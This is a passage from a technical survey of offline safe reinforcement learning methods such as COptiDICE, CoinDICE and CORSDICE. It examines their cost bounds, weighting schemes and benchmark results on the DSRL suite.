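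A second error comes from mini-batches. Because the logarithm is taken after averaging, the logarithm of a batch average is on average lower than that of the full average. This makes the cost bound too low on average, which is more dangerous than making it too high. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) establishes this downward bias for a broad family of robust objectives and gives limits on its size that shrink as batches grow. In the stripped-down case, with $\tau$ held at 1.74, the bias is about 0.0013 for batches of 32 and 0.00004 for batches of 1,024. It can be much larger when a few samples dominate the exponentials, as happens with large weights or a small $\tau$.

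Lee and colleagues accept the bias, use batches of 1,024 and report that this worked well. *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025) offers a replacement that modifies the KL divergence to allow unbiased mini-batch training. In one of its regression experiments, the older approach did about as well as the new one with batches of 1,000, so the replacement matters mainly when large batches are impractical.

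### From weights to a policy

The result of all this is a weight for each record, but a car needs an action. When states and actions are few, the policy follows directly from $d=w\,d_{\mathcal D}$. For continuous actions, Lee and colleagues train a policy network by weighted behavior cloning:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[w(s,a)\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

In the two-style example, the clone learns to drive cautiously three quarters of the time.

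The choice of weighted cloning is surprising, because the OptiDICE paper had rejected it. Lee, Jeon and colleagues wrote that it "does not work well in practice". They explained that the network learns only from records that the optimal policy would also produce, and these become scarce when that policy differs greatly from the behaviour policy. They instead matched the network to the optimal policy in all recorded states, using a cloned behaviour policy as a reference.

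For safety, the neglected states are a bigger problem than the wasted data. Suppose the optimal policy never follows a lorry at five metres. Every record of that situation then gets zero weight, even those in which a driver braked and got out of it, so the cloned policy learns nothing about what to do if it ends up there by mistake. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, identify these zero-weight states as a main weakness of OptiDICE in large state spaces. Semi-gradient variants avoid them, but their weights can no longer be used to estimate cost.

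The choice of $f$ reduces the problem. In their continuous tasks, Lee and colleagues used a function that is quadratic above 1 and has a logarithmic slope below 1, so a negative advantage gives a weight of $\exp(e/\alpha)$ instead of zero. But an advantage of $-0.5$ with $\alpha=0.1$ still gives a weight below 0.01. The effective number of records, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is a quick check on how concentrated the weights are. If a policy has weight 10 on a tenth of the data and zero on the rest, the effective number is a tenth of the dataset.

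The bound also applies only to the weights, not to the cloned policy that the car runs. If some drivers in the log passed an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a network that fits the two options badly may steer between them, and the cost estimate does not account for this. Lee and colleagues' network outputs a mixture of five normal distributions, which can represent both options but does not guarantee a good fit.

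### What CoinDICE guarantees

Lee and colleagues took the idea of the bound from *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), which puts a confidence interval around the value of a given policy. *CoinDICE* perturbs the dataset within a divergence ball and takes the lowest and highest resulting values as the ends of the interval. Dai, Nachum and colleagues prove that the interval has the intended coverage as the number of samples $n$ goes to infinity, if the samples are independent, the underlying optimisation has a unique solution, and the true correction is bounded and lies within the class of functions used to fit it.

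The theorem also determines the radius. For a two-sided 95% interval, the radius is $3.84/n$, where 3.84 is the 95% quantile of the $\chi^2$ distribution with one degree of freedom. The theorem's divergence is twice the plain KL divergence, so the correct limit on plain KL is $1.92/n$, as in Dai and colleagues' algorithm listing. Lee and colleagues' account of CoinDICE omits the factor of one half, which makes the margin about 41% wider than necessary. For an upper bound alone, Duchi and colleagues' one-sided result gives $1.35/n$ at 95%, so the example's $\epsilon=0.02$ suits a dataset of about 68 independent samples.

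The number of independent samples is hard to determine. Two thousand trips of 1,000 steps contain two million samples, but the steps within a trip resemble each other closely. Treating each step as independent gives an $\epsilon$ a thousand times smaller than treating each trip as one sample, and a margin about 32 times smaller. In tabular experiments, Lee and colleagues set $\epsilon=0.1/N$ for $N$ trajectories of up to 50 steps. The resulting margin is anywhere from about 0.45 to 3.2 standard errors, depending on how strongly the steps are correlated, so this $\epsilon$ is a tuning parameter and not a confidence level.

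Dai and colleagues also prove a version for finite $n$, with a larger radius and an extra correction. Their printed formula for the radius has its signs reversed, but the correct one follows from the inequality above it. For $n=10{,}000$ and two small function classes, each of VC dimension 5 (a standard measure of flexibility), the 3.84 becomes more than 3,000, and the extra correction alone widens the interval by about 0.6 on each side for costs between 0 and 1. This bound is too loose to be useful for an average cost of 0.1. Dai and colleagues call this version conservative and use the asymptotic one in their experiments.

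There, they repeated each estimate 200 times and counted how often the interval contained the true value. Coverage was close to the target on a two-armed bandit and better than that of the alternatives on two small grid tasks. On a simulated robot arm with a neural network, coverage fell below the target, probably because training did not find the optimum. The robot arm test was also lenient, because the "true" value came from an ensemble of similar networks and so left out the error they share.

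### Optimising against the bound

All these results apply to a policy chosen without looking at the data. COptiDICE searches for the policy with the highest reward among those whose cost bound is within the budget, and it computes the bound from the same records that guide the search. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) explains why this breaks the guarantee. If a test wrongly passes an unsafe policy with probability $\delta$, testing two policies on the same data and accepting either one that passes can be wrong with probability up to $2\delta$. If 20 policies are all slightly over budget, each is tested with a 95% bound, and their errors are independent, at least one passes with probability 64%. Policies tested on one dataset have correlated errors, which lowers this figure, but a gradient search considers far more than 20 policies. The same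 effect made action A pass in the earlier table of five actions.

The guarantee can still hold in one idealised case. Duchi and colleagues prove that, if the optimum is unique, minimising the robust bound itself gives a bound that still covers the best achievable value with the intended probability as $n$ grows. This is because the search settles on one solution, so in the limit it behaves like a fixed choice. Similar reasoning may extend to a cost constraint. But it gives no guarantee for a large network and a finite log, where many policies look almost equally good and the search favours those whose cost is underestimated by chance.

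CoinDICE also recomputes the correction $w$ of the policy under evaluation for each perturbed dataset, whereas COptiDICE keeps the $w$ it already has. Reusing $w$ avoids a nested optimisation and makes the method practical, but the resulting bound accounts only for sampling error, not for errors in $w$. The cost bound in COptiDICE is therefore best seen as a safety margin that adapts to the evidence. It is not a valid 95% bound, even with the radius that CoinDICE prescribes.

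The standard remedy is to hold out some data. Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the trajectories to find one candidate policy and the rest to test it once, and their algorithm returns no policy if the test fails. *StepCOPS* (2026), a method for choosing among language-model policies, still holds out data this way. It splits the data by trajectory, fixes everything on the first part and uses the second only for the certificate, with a correction for the number of candidates. Someone using COptiDICE could likewise freeze the cloned policy and compute a CoinDICE bound for it on unseen trips, which would also catch cloning errors.

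Splitting the dataset leaves less evidence both for choosing a policy and for certifying it. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) found in *SNPL* that splitting and multiple-testing corrections often fail to certify good policies when effects are small relative to noise. They instead limit how much the choice of policy can depend on any one data point, which lets them use the whole dataset for both purposes. However, their method assumes that actions don't affect later situations, so it doesn't apply to driving.

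### Experiments with safe and unsafe data

The original 2022 experiments compare the two kinds of caution in COptiDICE: the divergence penalty, which keeps the policy near the data, and the cost bound. The first set uses 10,000 random decision processes with 50 states, four actions and $\gamma=0.95$. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, which is the hardest state to reach. Three actions have random costs, mostly close to 0 or 1, and the fourth has zero cost, so some policy always meets the cost limit of 0.1. The behaviour policy achieves 90% of the possible improvement over random behaviour and has a cost of either 0.09 or 0.11. Each dataset contains between 10 and 2,000 trajectories.

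When the behaviour policy was safe, methods that stayed close to the data did better. A planner that fitted a model to the data and treated it as exact far exceeded the cost limit on small datasets and did not improve on the behaviour policy's reward. The naive version of COptiDICE improved reward consistently and kept costs lower than the planner did, as did C-SPIBB, which falls back on the behaviour policy where data are scarce and adds a multiplier for cost. The full COptiDICE, with the cost bound, had the lowest cost and earned more reward than the planner and C-SPIBB.

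With the behaviour policy's cost raised by just 0.02, every baseline now violated the limit severely, and only the version with the cost bound generally met it. That version lost some reward on the smallest datasets but still did better there than the planner.

The two-style example suggests why. The divergence penalty pulls the policy toward the cost level in the data. If nine tenths of the records are cautious, the data cost 0.056 per step, and the penalty pulls the policy below the budget, which leaves some slack. If half are aggressive, the data cost 0.12, and the penalty pulls the policy above the budget. Only the multiplier $\lambda$ then holds the policy back, and it has to be 12.5 at $\alpha=1$, twice the 6.25 needed at a negligible $\alpha$. The policy then ends up exactly at its estimated limit, where any underestimate of cost is a violation. Staying close to the data is a form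 of pessimism about reward, because it prevents the policy from chasing value estimates that the records can't support. But it limits cost only as well as the drivers did, whereas the bound pushes cost down whatever the data look like.

These results are averages over the 10,000 problems, so the average cost could be below 0.1 even if a large minority of the policies violated the constraint. Lee and colleagues could compute the true cost of every policy, and counting the violations would have shown directly how often the bound failed after optimisation, but they report only means and standard errors.

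The second set uses four simulated control tasks from the Real-World RL suite: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid robot. A step has a cost of 1 if it breaks a task-specific safety rule, such as a limit on joint speed, and the average cost has to stay below 0.1 on the first two tasks and 0.3 on the others. The datasets contain 1,000 or 5,000 episodes from policies that an online safe-learning agent produced under various cost limits. Trajectories with higher reward usually also have higher cost.

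In the main comparison, 80% of the trajectories were safe. Plain cloning generally stayed within the limit but earned little reward. CRR, an offline algorithm without a cost constraint, earned much more but exceeded the limit. C-CRR, its constrained version, had lower costs than cloning on the three walking tasks but earned clearly less reward. Naive COptiDICE frequently exceeded the limit, while the full version was the most reliable method and earned far more than cloning. Larger values of $\epsilon$ made the full version more cautious, as intended.

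On the two-legged walker, Lee and colleagues also lowered the share of safe trajectories to 50% and 20%. Reward and cost both rose for every method. With mostly unsafe data, the naive version violated the limit severely, as it had in the random problems, and the bound again made the policy more robust.

The comparison favored COptiDICE in some respects. Each result averages five runs, and Lee and colleagues chose $\alpha$ for each task from three values, whereas someone with only a dataset has to choose it without trying out the candidates. None of the baselines cloned only the safe trajectories, although this would have been easy because 80% of the trajectories were safe. The comparison also omitted CPQ, which appeared at about the same time.

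## When the weights no longer measure cost

COptiDICE can estimate a policy's cost only because its weights describe how often the policy would visit each recorded situation. Several later DICE methods changed the training procedure to earn more reward on large tasks. In 2025, Kim and colleagues showed that this change also alters what the weights mean. The weights still lead to a good policy, but averaging the reweighted costs no longer gives that policy's cost.

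### Dropping part of the gradient

OptiDICE, the reward-only predecessor of COptiDICE, performs worse than other offline algorithms on large tasks. One likely reason is that its loss contains the difference $r+\gamma\nu(s')-\nu(s)$. To reduce this difference for one record, a training step raises $\nu(s)$ and lowers $\nu(s')$. Consecutive states in a drive are nearly identical inputs to a neural network, so the two changes partly cancel.

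Semi-gradient methods treat $\nu(s')$ as fixed and adjust only $\nu(s)$, as the Bellman update of an ordinary critic does. *Dual RL* (Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing methods by this criterion. OptiDICE uses the full gradient. Conservative Q-learning, on which CPQ is based, is a semi-gradient method in the same family, as is f-DVL, which the paper introduces.

Kim and colleagues study a simplified version called SemiDICE, which trains $\nu$ together with a critic $Q$:

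$$\min_\nu\;\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\nu(s)+\alpha f_0^*\Big(\tfrac{Q(s,a)-\nu(s)}{\alpha}\Big)\Big],\qquad \min_Q\;\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(r+\gamma\nu(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $f_0^*(y)=\max_{x\ge0}\,(xy-f(x))$. With a price on cost, $r$ becomes $r-\lambda c$. The term $\nu(s)$ is an average over all recorded states, whereas OptiDICE uses only starting states. Since $Q$ predicts an average over next states, SemiDICE also avoids the single-outcome error that gave lucky and unlucky overtakes different weights in OptiDICE.

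SemiDICE gets much more reward than OptiDICE. On nine simulated locomotion datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark without costs, SemiDICE's average score was 75, compared with 49 for OptiDICE, and it scored higher on eight of the nine.

### From visits to actions

At OptiDICE's solution, the derivative of the loss with respect to $\nu(s)$ is zero for every state. This derivative combines the trips that start in $s$, the records that lead into $s$ and the records of actions taken in $s$, so setting it to zero gives the flow constraint. SemiDICE ignores the records that lead into $s$, which leaves a different condition:

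$$\sum_a\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,w(s,a)=1\quad\text{for every state }s.$$

The weights within each state now average 1, regardless of how often the new policy would visit that state. They equal $\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$, which Kim and colleagues call a policy correction, as opposed to a stationary distribution correction. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning*, independently reached the same result for tasks without a cost limit.

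The flow constraint breaks when training ignores the gradient of $\nu(s')$ after replacing the starting states. The replacement alone changes nothing if the drivers and the new policy start in the same states, because the starting-state term then equals $\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}[\nu(s)-\gamma\nu(s')]$.

Other semi-gradient methods have related problems. In f-DVL, the weights in each state average $(1-\beta)/\beta$, where $\beta$ is a tuning parameter. At $\beta=0.9$ the average is 0.11, so a cost estimate based on these weights would be too low by a further factor of nine.

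The penalty for departing from the data also changes. Kim and colleagues show that SemiDICE approximately solves a problem in which the penalty depends on how much the policy's action probabilities differ from the drivers'. OptiDICE also penalises a policy for reaching rare states through common actions, but SemiDICE drops that penalty.

### A worked example

Suppose a car is always either at a safe distance from the lorry or too close to it, and each step spent too close costs 1. In both states the driver can hold back, which puts the car at a safe distance in the next step, or close up, which puts it too close. The drivers in the log closed up 10% of the time, so they spent 10% of their time too close. The new policy closes up half the time, so it would spend half its time too close, and its true cost without discounting is 0.50 per step.

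The policy correction is $0.5/0.1=5$ for closing up and $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$ for holding back. In each state, these corrections average $0.1\times5+0.9\times0.56=1$, so the records of being too close still make up 10% of the total weight, and the estimated cost is 0.10.

With a limit of 0.20, the estimate of 0.10 satisfies the constraint, while the true cost of 0.50 violates it. The multiplier $\lambda$ therefore falls, which encourages the policy to close up even more. The estimate stays at 0.10 whether the policy always closes up or never does. If the drivers had been too close 25% of the time, $\lambda$ would rise without end, even for a policy that always held back. The same error can therefore cause either violations or over-conservatism. Kim and colleagues report that adding a multiplier to SemiDICE in this way completely fails to satisfy the cost constraint.

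More data would not help, because the error does not come from sampling. With $\epsilon=0.02$ and no flow constraint, COptiDICE's safety margin raises the estimate only from 0.10 to about 0.23, less than half the true cost.

The error depends on whether the action or the resulting state incurs the cost. If closing up itself incurred the cost of 1, the estimate would be $0.1\times5=0.50$, which is correct. A policy correction accounts for changes in how often the policy takes an action in a given state, but not for changes in how often it visits that state. Costs for being in a dangerous place are therefore more prone to this error than costs such as joint torque, which depend directly on the action.

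### Recovering the state weights

Kim and colleagues' method, CORSDICE, keeps SemiDICE for learning the policy and adds a separate step for measuring its cost. The missing part is a state weight $w(s)$, the share of time the new policy spends in a state divided by that state's share of the data. Given the policy correction $w(a\mid s)$, CORSDICE finds $w(s)$ by solving

$$\max_{w(s)\ge0}\;-\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D}\big[f(w(s))\big]\quad\text{subject to}$$

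$$w(s)\,d_{\mathcal D}(s)=(1-\gamma)p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{\bar s,\bar a}P(s\mid\bar s,\bar a)\,w(\bar s)\,w(\bar a\mid\bar s)\,d_{\mathcal D}(\bar s,\bar a)\quad\text{for every }s.$$

The constraint alone determines the weights, and the convex function $f$ only makes them easier to compute from samples. In the example, half of the new policy's actions are closing up, so it must spend half of its time too close. That state makes up 10% of the data, so its weight is 5. Multiplying the 10% by the two corrections gives the correct estimate, $0.10\times5\times1=0.50$.

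As in COptiDICE, a multiplier for the constraint, here $\mu(s)$, removes the unknown transition probabilities. The resulting loss is

$$\min_\mu\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{s_0\sim p_0}[\mu(s_0)]+\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[f_0^*\Big(\mathbb E_{a,s'}\big[w(a\mid s)\,(\gamma\mu(s')-\mu(s))\big]\Big)\Big].$$

The inner average covers all recorded actions and next states, but a log with continuous states usually has only one of each for any state. Using that single sample biases the loss. For example, suppose two equally likely samples give 0.5 and −0.5. Their average is 0, and a quadratic $f$ gives $f_0^*(0)=0$. Applying $f_0^*$ to each sample before averaging gives 0.125 instead. Large policy corrections magnify such differences.

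CORSDICE therefore trains an auxiliary network $A(s)$ by regression to predict the inner average. It then updates $\mu$ with the loss

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E[\mu(s_0)]+\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[(f_0^*)'(A(s))\,w(a\mid s)\,(\gamma\mu(s')-\mu(s))\big],$$

holding $A$ fixed. The samples now enter linearly, so their errors average out. Kim and colleagues prove that the optimal $\mu$ is the same as before if $A$ is exact. The state weight is then $w(s)=\max(0,(f')^{-1}(A(s)))$.

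Each training step updates SemiDICE on the reward $r-\lambda c$, then $A$ and $\mu$, and then $\lambda$. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises if $\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}[w(s)\,w(a\mid s)\,c]$ exceeds the per-step limit $\bar\kappa$ and falls otherwise. The last step trains the policy by weighted cloning, using only $w(a\mid s)$.

OptiDICE can give every record in a state zero weight. Cloning without the state weights avoids this because the policy corrections average 1 in every state, so at least one recorded action in each state keeps a positive weight.

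Xu, Li and colleagues see a drawback in this, because training on actions from states that a good policy never visits may worsen the network's output in other states. Their own method uses both corrections, and it repeatedly discards records with zero weight and retrains on the rest. With only the action ratio, its average score fell from 90.8 to 56.8 on locomotion tasks and from 80.3 to 51.3 on maze tasks. However, they attribute the drop to gaps in the trajectories, since discarding a record leaves the one before it without a continuation. CORSDICE does not discard records between rounds, so the result is only weak evidence about its cloning step.

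### Testing the weights

Kim and colleagues checked the theory on 300 random decision processes with 30 states and four actions. They collected 30 trajectories from each process, fitted a model to them and ran the algorithms on it. For each set of weights, they added up the violations of the flow constraint over all states. The total was zero only for OptiDICE and for SemiDICE with the extracted state weights. SemiDICE without those weights satisfied the condition for a policy correction, as did f-DVL with $\beta=0.5$. With well-chosen settings, the methods earned similar rewards, so the advantage of semi-gradients seems to appear only on larger tasks.

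A similar check works on an ordinary log. Without discounting, the weighted share of records that begin in a region should match the weighted share that end there. In the lorry example, policy corrections give weighted shares of 0.10 for records that begin too close and 0.50 for those that end too close. Checking that the weights average 1 overall would not reveal the problem, because policy corrections meet that condition.

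The next experiment measured how well the weights predict the discounted return of SemiDICE policies on D4RL. The errors are root mean squares:

| Robot | SemiDICE's weights alone | With extracted state weights | DualDICE | IHOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 90.62 | 20.70 | 58.08 | 78.61 |
| HalfCheetah | 87.58 | 26.44 | 162.81 | 57.92 |
| Walker2d | 111.63 | 9.20 | 20.53 | 90.01 |

DualDICE is an established method for estimating the stationary distribution correction of a given policy, and IHOPE derives state weights from a policy correction through adversarial training. Extraction had the smallest error on all three robots. The comparison with DualDICE is not quite equal, because DualDICE needs an explicit policy, which first has to be cloned from the weights. The experiment measured reward rather than cost. The same weights apply to both, but rare collisions are harder to estimate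 than a reward that arrives at every step.

*Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, a July 2026 paper, gives another way to estimate such weights for a given policy. The method starts with equal weights and refits them repeatedly, rescaling them to average 1. Unlike CORSDICE, it draws the next action from the policy, so it may have to evaluate actions that aren't in the log.

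### CORSDICE on the benchmark

On the standard benchmark for offline safe learning, CORSDICE earned more reward on average than BC-Safe in all three groups of tasks. Costs are normalised, so 1 is the limit:

| Tasks | BC-Safe: reward / cost | CORSDICE: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (21 tasks) | 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.40 / 0.71 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8 tasks) | 0.49 / 0.84 | 0.54 / 0.77 |
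| MetaDrive (9 tasks) | 0.45 / 0.18 | 0.62 / 0.85 |

CORSDICE stayed within the cost limit on all 38 tasks, while BC-Safe exceeded it on eight. CORSDICE earned more reward on 25 of the 30 tasks where both stayed within the limit. Its largest advantage was in simulated driving, where BC-Safe's cost was less than half the limit. When Kim and colleagues tightened the limit, CORSDICE's cost fell, but the other methods' costs sometimes rose.

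The perfect safety record partly reflects how Kim and colleagues chose the results. For every method, they reported the highest return among the agents that were safe in the simulator. Someone with only logged data can't select agents this way. CORSDICE also used more than 90% of the budget on ten tasks, which left little room for error.

The extension D-CORSDICE replaces the simple policy network with a diffusion model, which generates an action by gradually removing noise. The model first learns to imitate all the recorded actions. The policy correction then steers it toward better actions, and the method selects the one with the highest $Q$ from up to 128 candidates. Kim and colleagues tested it on 26 tasks with budgets of 5 or 10, using three random seeds. Only D-CORSDICE and FISOR, another diffusion-based method, met the limit on every task. D-CORSDICE earned more on average in Bullet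 Safety Gym (0.47 against 0.39) and MetaDrive (0.43 against 0.36), and about the same in Safety-Gymnasium. Selecting the candidate with the highest $Q$ favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates, and the estimate that sets $\lambda$ does not account for this selection.

### Accuracy instead of inflation

CPQ deliberately raises its cost estimates, and COptiDICE uses an upper bound. CORSDICE instead aims for the correct value. Its results suggest that a multiplier can work well offline if the cost estimate responds correctly to changes in the policy. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces both unsafe and overly cautious policies to biased cost estimates that distort the multiplier. Chemingui and colleagues describe estimating a policy's cost from recorded data as highly unstable.

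It is harder to say how much of the earlier failures came from estimation error. CORSDICE learns the policy and measures cost differently from COptiDICE, so its better results can't be attributed to the cost estimate alone. The clearest evidence is the comparison between CORSDICE and SemiDICE plus a multiplier, which learn the policy the same way and differ only in how they estimate cost. But SemiDICE plus a multiplier failed because of the semi-gradient, which COptiDICE does not use, so that failure cannot explain why COptiDICE's policies exceeded their limits.

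Even weights that target the right quantity are not always enough, because a finite log gives a noisy estimate, as Lee and colleagues found with the naive version of COptiDICE. CORSDICE remains exposed to this error. In principle, its combined weights could be used in COptiDICE's upper bound, since they satisfy the flow constraint that the bound requires. This would add a margin for sampling error but lower reward somewhat.

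Some methods depend less on a precise cost estimate. Brahmanage and Kumar stopped training their cost critic after 20%, 50% or 80% of the usual steps and found only slightly more violations. Their method uses the critic to rule out actions that don't fit the remaining budget, so moderate errors may leave many decisions unchanged. An undertrained critic is also less of a problem than an estimate that stays at 0.10 whatever the policy does.

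Reweighting cannot reveal a danger that is missing from the data. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, another 2026 paper, states formally that the ratio exists only if the data cover every situation the policy would visit. If no driver in the log had followed the lorry too closely, the state weight would have no record to multiply, and the estimated cost of tailgating would be zero.

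## Judging a policy by its reward and cost on benchmarks

Most recent comparisons of offline safe methods use DSRL, the benchmark from Liu and colleagues. CPQ and COptiDICE both did well in the papers that introduced them, but on DSRL each exceeded the cost limit on many tasks, and CPQ earned almost no reward on many of the others. The published scores average over budgets, training runs and sometimes tasks, and each average can hide a violation.

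### Tasks, data and scores

DSRL has 38 tasks in three simulators. Safety Gymnasium provides 21. In 16, a point robot or a small car drives to goals, drives in circles, presses buttons or pushes objects. In the other five, a walking or swimming robot has to limit its speed. Bullet Safety Gym provides eight shorter tasks, in which a ball, car, drone or four-legged robot moves between two boundaries or follows a circle. The remaining nine are driving tasks in MetaDrive, where collisions, leaving the road and speeding add to the cost.

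To collect data, Liu and colleagues trained seven online safe-learning algorithms while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit, and kept the policies fairly random so that they would explore widely. In MetaDrive, they varied the aggressiveness of a rule-based driver model. Where many trajectories had similar total reward and total cost, they removed some, which left more than 75,000 overall. The remaining data covers low-cost and high-cost behaviour more evenly than an ordinary driving log would.

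The benchmark rescales the reward $R_\pi$ and the cost $C_\pi$ of an average episode:

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R_\pi-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}},\qquad C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{C_\pi}{\kappa}.$$

Here $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task, so a policy with a return below $r_{\min}$ scores below 0. The highest return often comes from a trajectory that far exceeds the cost budget, especially in the running and speed-limit tasks. A normalized reward of 0.5 may therefore be close to the best possible within a budget, so it is more useful to compare a policy's reward with BC-Safe's than with 1.

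Liu and colleagues trained every method at three cost budgets, with three random seeds for each, and tested each policy in 20 episodes. The budgets are 20, 40 and 80 in Safety Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators. Each published score is an average over nine policies and 180 episodes. A method counts as unsafe if its average normalized cost is above 1, however high its reward.

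### What the averages hide

A policy that always has a cost of 15, whatever budget it trained with, has normalised costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 against budgets of 10, 20 and 40. The average is 0.875, so the policy counts as safe even though it exceeds the tightest budget by 50%. With these budgets, a policy whose cost doesn't change with its budget passes at any cost up to about 17. In Safety Gymnasium, the cutoff is about 34.

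The average can also be too harsh. Costs of 25, 15 and 30 against the same three budgets give an average normalized cost of 1.33, which counts as unsafe. But the method met two of the three budgets, which matters to someone with a budget of 40.

Averaging over seeds causes a similar problem. Chemingui and colleagues reran several methods on the Bullet tasks in 2025 with a single budget of 5, and reported the spread over three seeds. On DroneRun, CPQ's normalised cost was 2.35 with a standard deviation of 4.08. The standard deviation of three non-negative numbers is at most $\sqrt3$ times their mean, and reaches that maximum only if two of them are zero. Since $\sqrt3\times2.35\approx4.07$, two of the runs must have had practically no cost, while the third had a cost of about seven times the budget. CPQ's result on BallCircle, 1.11 ± 1.92, shows the same pattern. The pattern can also occur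 when a method is judged safe. The method that Chemingui and colleagues propose scored 0.68 ± 1.18 on DroneRun, which means that two runs had practically no cost and one had a cost of about twice the budget.

### CPQ and COptiDICE in 2023 and 2025

The main text of the 2023 paper covers 23 of the tasks and its appendix covers all 38. Kim and colleagues reran all 38 in 2025 with the same budgets, five seeds, ten times as many training steps and tuned settings for every method. Their list of comparison methods doesn't name CPQ, but their results include one further method whose scores follow CPQ's earlier ones closely, task by task, so it is almost certainly CPQ. Each cell gives reward / cost:

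| Tasks | BC-Safe | CPQ | COptiDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium, 2023, 15 tasks | 0.27 / 0.60 | 0.36 / 3.15 | 0.23 / 1.54 |
| Safety Gymnasium, 2023, all 21 | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.37 / 2.65 |
| Safety Gymnasium, 2025, all 21 | 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.41 / 2.19 | 0.48 / 1.78 |
| Bullet Safety Gym, 2023, 5 tasks | 0.48 / 0.84 | 0.17 / 1.03 | 0.44 / 2.86 |
| Bullet Safety Gym, 2023, all 8 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.33 / 1.12 | 0.55 / 2.55 |
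| Bullet Safety Gym, 2025, all 8 | 0.49 / 0.84 | 0.43 / 0.96 | 0.59 / 1.47 |
| MetaDrive, 2023, 3 tasks | 0.20 / 1.20 | −0.06 / 0.05 | 0.55 / 2.22 |
| MetaDrive, 2023, all 9 | 0.18 / 0.58 | −0.06 / 0.06 | 0.58 / 2.77 |
| MetaDrive, 2025, all 9 | 0.45 / 0.18 | −0.08 / 0.03 | 0.73 / 1.58 |

Averages over tasks hide large differences between tasks. In 2023, CPQ had a reward of 0.42 and a cost of 9.66 on CarButton1, and a reward of 0.37 and a cost of 12.51 on CarButton2. These two tasks account for nearly half of its average cost on the 15 Safety Gymnasium tasks. CPQ stayed within the averaged limit on 20 of the 38 tasks, but its reward was below 0.05 on 14 of those, so it was both safe and useful on only six. COptiDICE exceeded the limit on 21 of the 29 tasks outside MetaDrive.

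BC-Safe exceeded it on seven of the 38. Its poor average on the three selected MetaDrive tasks comes from a single cost of 3.25 on hard roads with sparse traffic. In the rerun, the cost on that task was 0.19, so the earlier figure is weak evidence about the method.

More training helped both pessimistic methods only somewhat. In the rerun, CPQ exceeded the cost limit on 17 tasks instead of 18. Its average cost of 0.96 on the Bullet tasks looks safe but includes 2.70 on BallRun, 1.40 on DroneRun and 1.31 on DroneCircle. COptiDICE exceeded the limit on 25 tasks. The selection of safe agents described earlier also makes these results look better than they otherwise would. Since violations remain despite the longer training and this selection, short training or unlucky settings can't be the main cause.

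Some later tables repeat earlier results. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with BC-Safe, CPQ and COptiDICE on 12 tasks, but the scores for these three match the 2023 scores to the last digit. In a tally of papers that found CPQ unsafe, this paper and the original therefore count as one experiment. The averages are also worth recomputing, because the comparison gives BC-Safe an average cost of 0.14 on five tasks whose listed costs average 0.52.

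### A method that barely responds to its budget

The rerun by Chemingui and colleagues makes a further test possible. If COptiDICE's cost were the same at every budget, its 2023 averages would determine what that cost is: the average normalised cost divided by $\tfrac13(\tfrac1{10}+\tfrac1{20}+\tfrac1{40})\approx0.058$. The costs measured at a budget of 5 can then be compared with this prediction:

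| Task | Reward, 2023 | Reward, budget 5 | Cost implied by the 2023 average | Cost measured at budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntCircle | 0.17 | 0.18 | 86 | 87 |
| DroneRun | 0.67 | 0.68 | 71 | 75 |
| BallRun | 0.59 | 0.53 | 60 | 54 |
| CarCircle | 0.49 | 0.49 | 54 | 54 |
| BallCircle | 0.70 | 0.71 | 45 | 47 |
| DroneCircle | 0.26 | 0.26 | 17 | 18 |
| AntRun | 0.61 | 0.61 | 16 | 16 |
| CarRun | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

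The agreement is close on all eight tasks, for both reward and cost. COptiDICE seems to learn much the same policy on each task whatever its budget. If so, it counts as safe only on the tasks where that policy happens to have a low cost.

The 2025 rerun suggests a reason. On 11 of the 16 navigation tasks in Safety Gymnasium, COptiDICE's reward was within 0.02 of the reward from plain cloning on the whole dataset, and its cost was usually similar. On PointButton2, for example, COptiDICE had a reward of 0.26 and a cost of 1.61, while plain cloning had 0.26 and 1.62. A strong divergence penalty would produce this result, because a large $\alpha$ keeps all the weights near 1 and turns weighted cloning into ordinary cloning. The budget could also become irrelevant if the multiplier $\lambda$ stops changing or the cost estimate is far too low. Logs of the weights and of $\lambda$ would distinguish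 these explanations, but neither paper reports them.

CPQ, by contrast, seems to respond to its budget. The same calculation implies a cost of about 31 on CarRun and 60 on DroneRun in 2023, whereas the measured costs at a budget of 5 were 1 and 12. The comparison is rough because results differ so much between seeds.

### Reckless on one task, inert on another

CPQ's two seemingly opposite failures can both come from errors in the same filter. Suppose the true cost is 3 for braking and 12 for overtaking, and the budget is 8. A critic that predicts 60% of the true costs gives 1.8 and 7.2, so both actions pass and the policy overtakes for the extra reward. A critic that predicts three times the true costs gives 9 and 36, so neither action passes and training gives the policy no preference between them. The filter separates the two actions only if the critic predicts between about 0.67 and 2.67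 times the true costs. Critics trained on different tasks can easily end up on different sides of that range.

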